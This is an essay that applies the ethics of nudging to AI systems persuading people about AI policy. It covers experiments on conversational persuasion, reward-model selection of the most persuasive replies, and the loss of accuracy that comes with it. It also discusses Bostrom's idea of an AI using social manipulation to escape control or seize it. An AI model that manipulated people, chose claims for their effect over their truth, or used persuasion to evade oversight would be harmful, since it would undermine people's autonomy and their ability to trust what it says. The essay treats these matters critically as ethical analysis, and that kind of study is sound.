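# Nudge Ethics as a Guide to AI Persuasion on AI Policy

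## What nudging is and why it is applied to AI persuasion

A nudge is a change in how options are arranged or presented that predictably steers people toward one option and leaves the others open. For example, an employer nudges new staff to save by enrolling them in the pension plan and letting them opt out with a form. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known defence of nudging in two 2003 articles and then in their book *Nudge* (2008). They called their position libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people toward what is better for them while leaving them free to opt out. Nudging quickly appealed to politicians of different parties. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) noted that Thaler and Sunstein had advised Barack Obama in the United States and that David Cameron's camp had welcomed them in Britain.

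AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly in conversation, to change what people believe, support or do. It is a different practice from nudging, but it raises the same question of when one party may steer another for that person's own good. Defenders and critics of nudging have been working on that question for more than twenty years. In the hard case, which comes from AI safety, a developer has an AI system that it trusts and that argues better than any human, while other developers are about to build something that could kill everyone. May the first developer use its system to change the minds of ministers and voters, so that governments halt the work?

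### Choice architecture and the biases it works on

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, when it affects what people choose. It matters because people don't always work out the best option for themselves. They rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort and usually work well enough, but also produce systematic errors, which psychologists call biases. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) list several biases found over three decades of experiments. People make forecasts that violate the rules of probability, choose differently when a problem is worded differently, and value present consumption so heavily that they have trouble controlling themselves.

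Wording alone can affect what people choose. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives the example of patients deciding whether to have a risky medical procedure. They are far more likely to agree if told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than if told that 10 percent are dead, though the two statements mean the same thing. The framing also affects doctors, who might be expected to know better.

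Defaults can work without any words at all. A default is whatever happens to a person who does nothing. In most American workplace savings plans, known as 401(k) plans, employees had to complete a form in order to join; under automatic enrolment they are in unless they take steps to leave. They get the same information either way. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study in which the switch raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 percent. (Where the employer adds money of its own, most employees join sooner or later under either rule, so part of what the default changes is how soon they start.)

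It is less clear why defaults are so powerful. Employees may read the default as a recommendation from someone who has thought about it, or they may put off the effort of changing it. Thaler and Sunstein say the choice between these explanations does not much matter for their purposes, but it matters a good deal for judging persuasion, because only employees who take the default as advice are responding to something like a reason.

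Biases do not make people choose badly in every field. Sunstein and Thaler treat the quality of choice as an empirical question. People choose well among ice-cream flavours, where they have experience and good information, and less well among medical treatments or investments. In Thaler and Sunstein's most striking evidence, researchers showed employees the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled investment portfolios, one of them the employee's own and the other two modelled on the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. On this reasoning, AI policy looks like a field in which most people choose poorly, since few have any experience of it. That makes it tempting to steer their choices, but it does not show that anyone else is qualified to do so.

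### The cafeteria and Save More Tomorrow

Bovens treats two examples as paradigm cases of a nudge because Thaler and Sunstein discuss them so often. One is a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. Sunstein and Thaler give her four possible policies. She can choose the order that she thinks will leave customers best off, choose at random, choose the order that will make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Nobody would argue for the random order or the fattening one. The last policy is hard to carry out, even though it sounds respectful, because for part of the menu what customers choose depends on the order she picks. If she puts the fruit before the desserts and customers eat more apples, with every dish still available at the same price, she has nudged them.

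Thaler and Sunstein also consider a bolder director, who moves the desserts to another part of the room so that diners must make the small effort of getting up to fetch one after the meal. On a standard economic analysis, this makes dessert-eaters worse off and benefits nobody. Thaler and Sunstein reply that some diners would welcome the change, because they would eat a dessert placed in front of them but could resist with a little help. They accept the arrangement as long as the desserts are not hard to find. So refusing a nudge may take some effort, and their defence depends on keeping that effort small.

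The other example, Save More Tomorrow, is a savings plan that Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi. Well before a pay rise, the employer invites employees to commit part of their future rises to their pension savings. Those who join contribute more with each rise until they reach a preset limit or opt out.

The plan relies on several biases. People part more easily with money they have never held, which psychologists call the endowment effect. They also find it easier to be strong-willed about next year than about today, which Bovens compares to Augustine's prayer to be made chaste, but not yet. Benartzi and Thaler (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, add loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Because the contribution takes only a portion of each pay rise, employees never see their pay fall. Inertia then keeps them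 in the plan. In a passage that the University of Rochester quotes in an account of Thaler's work, Thaler and Benartzi acknowledge that the plan takes the tendency that makes people postpone saving "and puts it to use".

The plan seems to have worked. The first company to adopt it, in 1998, was a mid-size manufacturer. Thaler and Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* reports that 78 percent of the employees who received the offer joined, 80 percent of those were still in the plan at the fourth pay rise, and participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. These figures are for people at one firm who chose to join, so they are weak evidence of what the plan would do for the employees who turned it down.

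Longer-run results are more modest. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers work on how people's later decisions undermine the effect of automatic enrolment and automatic increases on their eventual wealth. It also gives the best reason to think that employees wanted the help. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68 percent said they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to start saving more soon, but only 3 percent did.

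### Libertarian paternalism and its four supports

*Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's formal definition of a nudge from their 2008 book. A nudge is any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Bans, heavy taxes and large rewards are therefore not nudges.

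In Sunstein and Thaler's doctrine of libertarian paternalism, a policy is paternalistic if the planner tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off, and libertarian if people remain free to opt out. They use "paternalistic" as a description, not a criticism. Their standard for "better off" changed over time. In their first 2003 article, they intended to measure it "as objectively as possible", but in their 2008 book they wrote that people should be better off "as judged by themselves".

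The mature position on nudging rests on four claims. First, steering is unavoidable, because whoever presents options has to present them in some way. Second, people can easily opt out. Third, the steering benefits them by their own judgement, not merely the planner's. Fourth, the planner can defend the steering publicly to the people it affects.

The right to opt out protects people's freedom to choose and also limits the damage when a planner is wrong. Sunstein and Thaler recommend it to confident planners as a precaution, because their plans may be confused or ill-motivated, and people who can refuse a bad plan will suffer less from it. Someone who hands the planning to an AI system needs this precaution more than a cafeteria director does.

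### From the counter to the conversation

Extending the idea of nudging from cafeteria counters to conversations takes some argument, and Bovens supplies most of it by comparing nudges with public campaigns against drug use or domestic violence. Such a campaign may tell people something new, such as the death rate associated with cocaine, or present what they already know so forcefully that they act on it. In both cases, Bovens says, the campaigner gives people reasons or makes their existing reasons more vivid, and intends them to make a fully autonomous decision. But a campaigner can also frame the facts. An advertisement stating the percentage of people who have registered as organ donors is more effective than one stating the percentage who have not, though the information is the same. Bovens says a campaign has "a bit of Nudge in it" to the extent that it relies on such effects.

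AI persuasion mixes reasons with nudges, and it is hard for an outsider to measure how much of each is present. A system that tells a legislator about a failed safety test has given her a reason. But the same system may also, without saying anything inaccurate, have chosen that fact from ten true ones because of something she let slip about her children, and put it in the tone most likely to frighten her.

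A narrow definition of nudging would exclude most AI persuasion but do little to resolve the ethical concern. Bovens mentions a suggestion, which he credits to Alice Obrecht, that a nudge must alter the actual situation of choice. A picture of cancerous lungs on a cigarette packet would then be a nudge, but the same picture on a billboard would not, and neither would most AI persuasion. Yet people were troubled by nudges because they saw them as influence that works through people's errors, and a billboard or a chatbot can work that way too.

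Persuasion also tries to change more than a nudge does. Bovens doubts that a nudged person has really changed her preferences if she takes the healthy snack in the rearranged cafeteria but goes back to ice cream everywhere else. A nudge for pension saving can succeed without changing anyone's opinion of saving. A campaign on AI policy succeeds only if people come to hold a view, or at least vote and legislate as though they did, and the view has to hold up against opponents' arguments. This gives the persuader some incentive to use good arguments, which may last better than tricks. It also raises the stakes for the person being persuaded, who could lose control over what she believes as well as what she does.

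### The proposal to use aligned AI for persuasion

The rescue proposal has no canonical statement, but a close first-hand source is Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. Magma faces what he calls action risk, which is that its system, once put to work, may turn out to have goals nobody intended and may take power from humanity in pursuing them. It also faces inaction risk, which is that a less cautious developer may go ahead if Magma holds back. Karnofsky concludes that Magma's main goal should be to keep others from causing a catastrophe without causing one itself, and he goes through ways an aligned system, one that reliably pursues what humans want, could help.

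Several of these involve persuading people. The system could help create evidence and demonstrations of the danger. As an adviser, it could devise a global governance scheme that would slow the race between developers, along with a "compelling set of arguments" for it. In partnership with a government or an international body, it could help with "improving and advocating for good regulatory frameworks". Karnofsky also wants Magma's staff to test constantly for misalignment and, if they find a major threat, to use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development across the board. But he groups advocacy with resource accumulation and military applications, in a category that "brings many concerns of its own".

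He does not propose manipulation, either. He wants Magma to train its systems to be honest, among other things, and defines honesty roughly as giving non-deceptive answers to relatively straightforward questions. For example, he would have people ask the system whether a given person will be "free from unusual manipulation" if they follow its recommendation. But he admits that nobody yet has a clear way to train a system to be honest rather than to give answers that seem honest to the most sophisticated human judges. A "trusted" AI is therefore one that its developers have confidence in, and that confidence could be misplaced.

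The full proposal goes further than Karnofsky's list because the persuasion itself is supposed to stop the dangerous work. People are drawn to this stronger version because they doubt the weaker one. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay on how to get the world past the danger, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of AI catastrophe. He writes that deploying the language model GPT-4 on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments "will be cool" but would not keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

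This forecast can be contested, since governments restricted biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals after ordinary human argument. But if Yudkowsky is right, persuasion at the level of a well-read advocate is not enough, and a would-be rescuer has to hope for something far more persuasive. The case for using the influence then gets stronger as the influence gets harder to resist, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for a defence of nudging.

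This literature also treats the same ability as a threat. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. An AI with this power could escape human control, get support and encourage people to act as it wished. Bostrom counts such a power as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The skill would be the same whether an AI used it for a rescue or to seek control, and a minister it convinced could not tell from the conversation alone which it was doing.

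Both halves of the proposal concern things already happening in late 2026. In experiments, AI systems measurably change people's minds through conversation, and companies, politicians and campaigners are publicly arguing over whether to slow work on the most capable systems.

### Three differences and five tests

Thaler and Sunstein based their defence of nudging on examples like cafeteria fruit displays and pension defaults, and AI persuasion differs from these in strength, personal tailoring and secrecy. Strength matters because the defence assumes that people can easily resist the influence. Every customer sees the same counter and every employee gets the same default, while an AI system can fit its argument to each listener's fears and loyalties. Secrecy results partly from this tailoring, since two people who heard different arguments cannot easily compare notes. The conversations are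 also private, whereas anyone can inspect a cafeteria or read a pension form and complain about it. The operator's instructions to the system may be hidden as well.

Whether the defence can stretch that far depends on its conditions, which a cafeteria meets almost without effort and an AI campaign may not. Together with the standing objection that nudges work through people's mistakes, they yield five tests:

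1. Whether the influence gives people reasons that they can weigh, or exploits their biases.
2. Whether it serves the people it is meant to persuade, by their own judgement, and who gets to decide that. (A halt to AI development would protect bystanders too. Sunstein and Thaler have a separate name, libertarian benevolence, for steering in the interest of vulnerable third parties.)
3. Whether people who do not want to go along can easily resist. A voter can close the chat window, but she cannot opt out of a law that other voters came to support in theirs.
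4. Whether the persuader has disclosed what people need to know, and whether the influence still works once they know it.
5. Who controls the persuader, and whether the people on the receiving end can check or contest that control. The claim that steering is unavoidable comes in here, since even if it is true it leaves open who should do the steering.

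## Deciding whether the influence works through reasons or through bias

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save more for her retirement. One is to work out with her what compound interest would add if she put aside a little more each month. The other is to change the default on her pension form and rely on her to leave it alone, as most people do. She may end up with the same pension either way, but critics of nudging think the difference matters because only the first gives her reasons. The first test for an AI persuader, drawn from their objection, is whether it gives people reasons they can weigh or works through their biases.

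### The objection that nudges exploit bias

The philosophers Hausman and Welch gave this objection an influential form in a 2010 reply to Thaler and Sunstein, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, in the narrow sense of which options a person can choose, from autonomy, the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge hardly affects freedom in this sense. But they argue that when a planner pushes people toward an option by means other than rational persuasion, those people's actions reflect the planner's tactics as well as their own view of the options.

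Hausman and Welch compare two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan. It may help her employees a great deal, since they have failed to save on their own, but it works mainly by giving them a new option. The other employer studies the limits of her employees' decision-making and designs a plan around those limits to raise their future contributions, which sounds much like Save More Tomorrow. Hausman and Welch see an important difference between the two plans, regardless of how each affects the employees' savings.

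Hausman and Welch also ask what would follow if subliminal messages worked. A government could get people to brush their teeth more often by briefly flashing the words "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television. They think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid punishment still makes a choice, though from fewer options, while the tooth-brusher has lost some control over his own thinking. So a gentle influence can be worse than a law, and a developer cannot defend AI persuasion just by pointing out that talk is milder than force.

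Bovens distinguishes nudges from some social advertising by asking what the chooser could accept as a reason. In an old example he uses, people buying a new car are prone to add an expensive radio, although they would never consider spending that much on the same radio a day later. If someone points this out, they try to correct themselves, either by refusing the radio or by deciding that it must be worth buying the next day too. Bovens thinks this urge suggests that the buyers had been acting on a rule they could not identify with. Similarly, nobody thinks a dish is better because it comes first in the line. But a drug user who learns the death rate from cocaine has learned something she can endorse as a reason to stop.

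One practical check is to tell the person what moved her and see whether she accepts it as a reason. A legislator who changed her mind because of a failed safety test would probably stand by her new view. If she changed her mind because the system brought up the failed test just after she had mentioned her children, she might want to think again.

Hausman and Welch admit that persuasion seldom works through reasons alone. People who think they are winning an argument may owe their success to a soft smile or an air of authority. But they maintain that "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains" between trying to persuade with facts and valid arguments and trying to take advantage of loss aversion or inattention. Their version of the test therefore depends on what the persuader is trying to do, which makes it hard to apply to a machine.

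In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) doubts that the distinction between informing and nudging holds outside philosophy. She retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, who defended a housekeeper, Mrs. Jones, on a charge of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Mrs. Jones had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon insisted that the decision was hers, set out the advantages of the deal and then the disadvantages, and finished by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went through the same considerations, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last, spent slightly longer on the remote possibility of jail and left out the remark about justice, and Mrs. Jones took the deal.

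Neither lawyer lied to her, and both gave her reasons. Lichtenberg concludes that anyone who informs people in real life has to leave something out and put the rest in some order, so informing almost always involves some nudging. That seems right, but the test is still useful. We have to apply it to each part of a conversation, such as a fact, the order of the facts or the tone, rather than to the conversation as a whole.

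### Nudges that give reasons or correct a bias

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) answers the objection by denying that nudges bypass reasoning. Most defenders of nudging concede that they do and argue that this is unavoidable. Levy disputes a picture of the mind that both critics and defenders take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which fast, automatic processes produce our biases and slow, conscious reflection does the real reasoning.

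In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy defines reasoning, roughly, as the capacity to respond appropriately to information. Fast processes often do this well. A walker who jumps back from a long thin shape on the path before checking whether it is a snake or a stick has responded sensibly to the evidence. Expert handball players choose worse moves when they have time to think. Levy argues that defaults and frames work similarly. There is evidence that people treat a default as an implied recommendation, and listeners learn something about what a speaker thinks from the speaker's choice of frame. On this view, a well-designed nudge is advice that people take in quickly.

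For defaults, the strength of his reply depends on whether its psychological assumptions are right, and nobody has settled how many employees take the default as advice and how many never get round to filling in the form.

The other half of Levy's argument is harder for defenders of AI persuasion to accept, because it denies arguments a special status. Slow reflection makes predictable mistakes too. People tend to accept an invalid syllogism, such as "All elephants have big ears; Dumbo has big ears; therefore Dumbo is an elephant", if its conclusion is true. They also understand a risk better when it is stated as 4 people in every 1,000 than as a percentage. Someone who knows this can mislead people with arguments at least as effectively as with nudges, whether by lying or by using only true statements. For Levy, an influence is disrespectful if its designer means it to mislead, whichever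 part of the mind it acts on, so a developer can't answer him just by saying that their system only ever gave people arguments.

A more modest defence is that a nudge can counteract an existing bias. Levy, in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, calls some influences nudges to reason because they make people more responsive to genuine evidence. Stating a risk as a frequency seems to be one. Hausman and Welch partly agree. They accept cooling-off periods and rules that require people to choose, because these offset human weaknesses without pushing anyone toward a particular option. They also object less to shaping people's choices when those choices would have been just as distorted anyway, as in a cafeteria that has to put some dish first. Even then, they say, deliberately shaping someone's choices imposes one person's will on another.

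Campaigners on AI risk might defend a frightening story as a correction for bias, because people find it hard to take seriously a disaster that has never happened. But people also overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and a campaigner who wants them to be more afraid is badly placed to judge which error they are making. If the corrections always favour the campaigner's view, they look much like ordinary pressure. An AI system would be closer to Hausman and Welch's examples if it suggested that a minister sleep on the decision, or asked her to put the other side's case before she made up her mind.

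### What being nudged does to self-guidance

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but thinks he has left out a step. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy has to say that some mental mechanism misfires in such cases. Parmer objects that calling the mechanism fast and automatic describes its symptoms without explaining what it does, so we cannot use that description to tell when the mechanism has gone wrong.

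Parmer's own account starts from the heuristics that people are disposed to use. The Status Quo Heuristic is to do nothing if you lack the information to make an informed decision, and the Satisficing Heuristic is to take the first option that is good enough. He divides nudging into three parts. The nudge is a feature of the situation that makes it possible to use the heuristic. A person is nudged when something triggers her disposition to use it. She performs a nudged action if she then decides as the heuristic directs. For example, a new employee is given a pension form with a default option, concludes that she doesn't know enough about pensions to choose, and leaves the default in place. She could have reached that conclusion and still decided, for reasons of her own, to fill in the form.

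The gap between being nudged and acting on it lets Parmer defend some nudges. He is concerned with self-guidance, a part of autonomy that consists in acting on one's own view of the matter and that requires reasoning well. A nudge is compatible with self-guidance, he argues, if it meets three conditions:

- The heuristic is a good rule for that situation.
- The person's own view of what matters plays a part in triggering it.
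- She can interrupt it if she thinks she has better reason to do something else.

Whether people can interrupt a nudge in this way is an empirical question, and Parmer knew of no direct study of it. If people's own reasons could not interrupt a nudge, the original objection would be much stronger.

Parmer then shows that a nudge can meet all three conditions and still be manipulative. A grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. They have used a sensible rule and judged the snack by their own standards, and they could have kept walking. The grocer relies on all of this to sell them something worse than they would have found at the tills. On Parmer's analysis, the grocer exploits their self-guidance and undermines their autonomy in some other respect.

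AI persuasion may resemble the grocer's shop more than a pension default. Parmer does not count merely providing information as a nudge, because it doesn't in itself set up a heuristic. But he gives accepting expert testimony as an example of a good rule of reasoning, provided that people can drop it when they have cause. A television viewer who hears a Dr. Smog deny that smoking causes lung cancer should stop trusting him if she thinks a cigarette maker pays his salary. A voter who treats a well-informed chatbot as an expert is also following a good rule, and someone who has given the chatbot secret instructions is counting on her to follow it.

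### Two ways of defining manipulation

Sunstein has since worked on a definition of manipulation, and its wording has changed. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he writes that a statement or action can count as manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of a book on the subject, he describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He says this captures many cases, but does not claim that it captures all of them.

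The two wordings give much the same answer for a pension default, but they can give different answers for a chatbot that supplies thirty facts, all on one side. The chatbot engages its listener's capacity for reflection, but it is doubtful that it respects that capacity. The newer wording therefore covers more of what is worrying about AI persuasion, but it is vaguer, since people will disagree about what respect requires. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein gives the example of an author who tells people how sad and distressed he will be if they don't find his argument convincing, an appeal that a chatbot can easily produce too.

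In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, Baron proposes an amendment that helps with the thirty facts. He distinguishes bad reflection from good reflection, which is actively open-minded and serves the decider's goals. Manipulation, on his account, is designed to prevent good reflection or the choice it would lead to. A persuader who gets someone to think hard about one side of a question in order to keep her from considering the other is therefore manipulating her.

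*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most rival accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an influential account of the first kind, equating manipulation with hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This account handles framing effects well. Its weakness is that most people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, though both are hard to miss, and Sunstein's distressed author likewise hides nothing.

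Robert Noggle's account belongs with the trickery group. Roughly, he holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator himself regards as a mistake. His account differs from Sunstein's definition when the persuader is sincere. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone, and his system makes a minister as frightened as he thinks the danger warrants. On Noggle's account he has not manipulated her, even if his estimate of the danger is badly wrong, but on Sunstein's he may have, if the system produced the fear in a way that left her no room to deliberate. The people who want to use AI to prevent a catastrophe are mostly sincere, but they are poor judges of their own case. That is a reason to prefer Sunstein's definition as a test of their campaigns, since it depends on the effect on the minister's thinking.

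(Some philosophers have given up on definitions altogether. Lichtenberg thinks manipulative acts share only overlapping features, and the survey chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will do.)

### How conversational AI changes minds

The most detailed evidence on how AI persuades comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The results are therefore in attitude points, which measure movement along that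 scale rather than the percentage of people who changed sides.

The researchers told some models only to be as persuasive as possible, and told others to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or recasting the issue to fit the listener's moral values (moral reframing). The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique that human canvassers use in long personal conversations, both did worse than the basic instruction.

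Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, made more difference, with gains of up to 51 percent. The most effective method the researchers tried was reward modelling. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's view. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. In the preprint of the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. That put it level with or ahead of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial system. The method did less for commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average.

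Tailoring arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. When the researchers gave models a participant's initial view and reasons for it, or trained them on data that included age, gender and party, the persuasive effect rose by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. This is some evidence against the idea that AI persuades by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses, though the models had only a short profile of each participant.

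The successful methods all had a high density of information, which the researchers measured as the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of additional persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models. These are associations between conditions. The average correlation across instructions was 0.77, but its credible interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of that link is quite uncertain.

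Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The team also estimated that if a campaigner combined the most persuasive settings of every kind, the effect would be 15.9 points, and the system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

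The models' false claims do not seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models that try to produce many facts seem to run short of true ones.

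### Selection, falsehood and volume

On this evidence, the classic objection fits a pension default much better than it fits a chatbot. An employee enrolled because she never filled in a form cannot give a reason for saving. Someone who has heard 25 factual claims can cite several as reasons. She would probably stand by them if a researcher told her they had persuaded her, so she passes the check that Bovens's argument suggests. The approaches that relied most on appeals to listeners' feelings and identities were less persuasive than facts. Defenders of AI persuasion can reasonably give this evidence considerable weight.

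But a stream of facts can mislead in ways that have little to do with bias, such as through selection. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages documentaries about neighbours who had escaped poverty by setting goals and working hard. Six months later, the viewers had higher aspirations, and their saving and school enrolment had improved slightly. The films were factual, but the researchers chose not to show equally factual films about people who had tried and failed. Most of us will forgive them, because the films helped the villagers and the stakes were modest. An AI system that argues for a halt to AI development selects facts in the same way, but on a question where the listener badly needs to hear the facts against a halt too.

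Falsehood is a more familiar fault, and it is harder to catch when a conversation contains many claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from newer systems. The persuasive conversations in their first experiment had a median length of 14 minutes. No listener can check claims at that rate, and the participants could hardly tell which ones were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

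The same study offers three possible explanations for why the number of claims matters so much, but can't determine which is right. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given listener finds convincing. Both would be persuasion by reasons, though in the second case the listener does the selecting. The third possibility is that people take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The list would then work as a nudge in Parmer's sense, since it sets up the rule "believe the side with more to say". That rule would be fair between two human speakers who both had to research their arguments, but it is a poor one when a machine can produce another ten points in a second, some of them false.

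The operator's aim also matters, and Hausman and Welch give it great weight. Reward modelling selects a reply for its predicted effect on the listener, so the system sends the most persuasive of the 12 drafts whether its argument is sound or misleading. Everything the listener sees may look like rational persuasion, but the operator has still taken the attitude that Hausman and Welch object to in a nudger, because the operator's criterion is what works on people. An operator who had the system pick the most accurate draft, or the one that best answered the listener's question, would be in a different moral position, even if the system sometimes sent the same words.

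A defender could answer that human campaigners also choose their facts for effect and often get them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make a related point, that the fair comparison is with the selective and misleading advocacy people already meet. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI persuasion is uniquely corrupt, but a weaker defence of a rescue campaign. Ordinary advocacy is tolerable partly because opponents supply what the advocate left out, and no opponent is present in a private conversation with a chatbot.

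An operator does not have to accept lower accuracy to make a model convincing. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to copy the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. When they optimised for persuasion directly, the models became more persuasive but less accurate.

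### One statistic in four versions

Suppose an AI system is trying to persuade a legislator to restrict chatbots in election campaigns. It could cite the accuracy figures from the 2025 study in four ways.

- **In full.** Across all models and conditions, 81 percent of claims were accurate and 19 percent were not. Results varied a good deal. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to use facts, 56 percent of its claims were accurate in one experiment and 72 percent in another. An AI model did the rating, and its scores agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers.
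- **Framed.** Almost one claim in five was inaccurate.
- **Selectively quoted.** When researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue from facts, 44 percent of its claims were inaccurate.
- **Falsified.** The study found that 81 percent of claims were inaccurate.

None of the philosophers discusses this case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Version | Hausman and Welch | Levy | Parmer | Sunstein (2025 wording) | Susser and colleagues |
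|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Framed | Condemn if the aim is to exploit a bias | Accept if the implied advice is honest | Accept if she can set the frame aside | Unclear | Condemn if she does not notice |
| Selectively quoted | No clear objection | Condemn | Condemn, as with the grocer | Probably condemn | Condemn if the omission is hard to discover |
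| Falsified | Condemn | Condemn | Condemn | Condemn, but as deception | Condemn |

The dispute over the framed version is real but minor, because a legislator can undo the frame by subtracting 19 from 100. Hausman and Welch would object if the operator chose the wording because people react more strongly to errors than to successes. They do allow shaping that nobody can avoid, and one of the two numbers has to come first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that although some jostling is inevitable on a packed subway car, this doesn't excuse a passenger who uses the crush to bump a rival job candidate out of the door on the way to their interview. Levy would say that the wording conveys that the speaker thinks the error rate is high, and for political information one in five arguably is high. The system can remove most of the problem by giving both numbers.

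The choice of theory matters most for the selective quotation. The figure is true, comes from a serious study, and bears on the question. The system hasn't used a default or an appeal to guilt, so the bias objection barely applies. Yet the quotation leaves the legislator with a much less accurate view than the framed version does, because she will assume that 44 percent is typical. Levy's remark about misleading people with true statements applies directly. So does Parmer's grocer example, because the legislator reasons well from the one result that the system put in front of her, like an item placed by the entrance. Noggle's verdict would depend on the operator. It is trickery if he knows about the 81 percent and wants her to believe something less accurate, but not if he honestly thinks GPT-4.5 is the best guide to what campaigns will use. Unlike someone reading a billboard, the legislator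 can ask whether the figure is typical, but this protects her only if she thinks to ask and the system answers truthfully.

All of these writers would condemn the falsified version, though Sunstein would class it as deception, which he separates from manipulation. Their agreement assumes that somebody meant to deceive. In the 2025 experiments, most of the inaccurate claims came from models that nobody had told to lie, so a campaign could give the legislator the 81 percent figure the wrong way round without anyone intending it. Hausman and Welch, who focus on aim, and Noggle, who focuses on sincerity, would then find no one at fault in the conversation itself. The fault lies earlier, with an operator who knew that a system tuned for persuasion might get nearly a third of its claims wrong and deployed it without checking them.

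## Asking whose good is served and who decides

An AI system could argue for a halt to AI development with accurate and fairly chosen figures and still be working for someone other than the person it is talking to. Defenders of nudging answer this kind of worry with the own-judgement standard, which requires that an influence make people better off "as judged by themselves". A pension planner can apply this standard fairly easily by asking employees what they want from retirement. A developer running a campaign on AI policy would also have to explain whether the campaign is meant to benefit the voters it addresses or everyone, and who gets to judge whether they are better off.

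### The own-judgement standard and its difficulties

Thaler and Sunstein accept the charge of paternalism, and Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains the standard as a limit on what a paternalist may do. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver picks the destination, and the device is paternalistic only about means, since the route it gives her is supposed to be better than the one she would choose herself.

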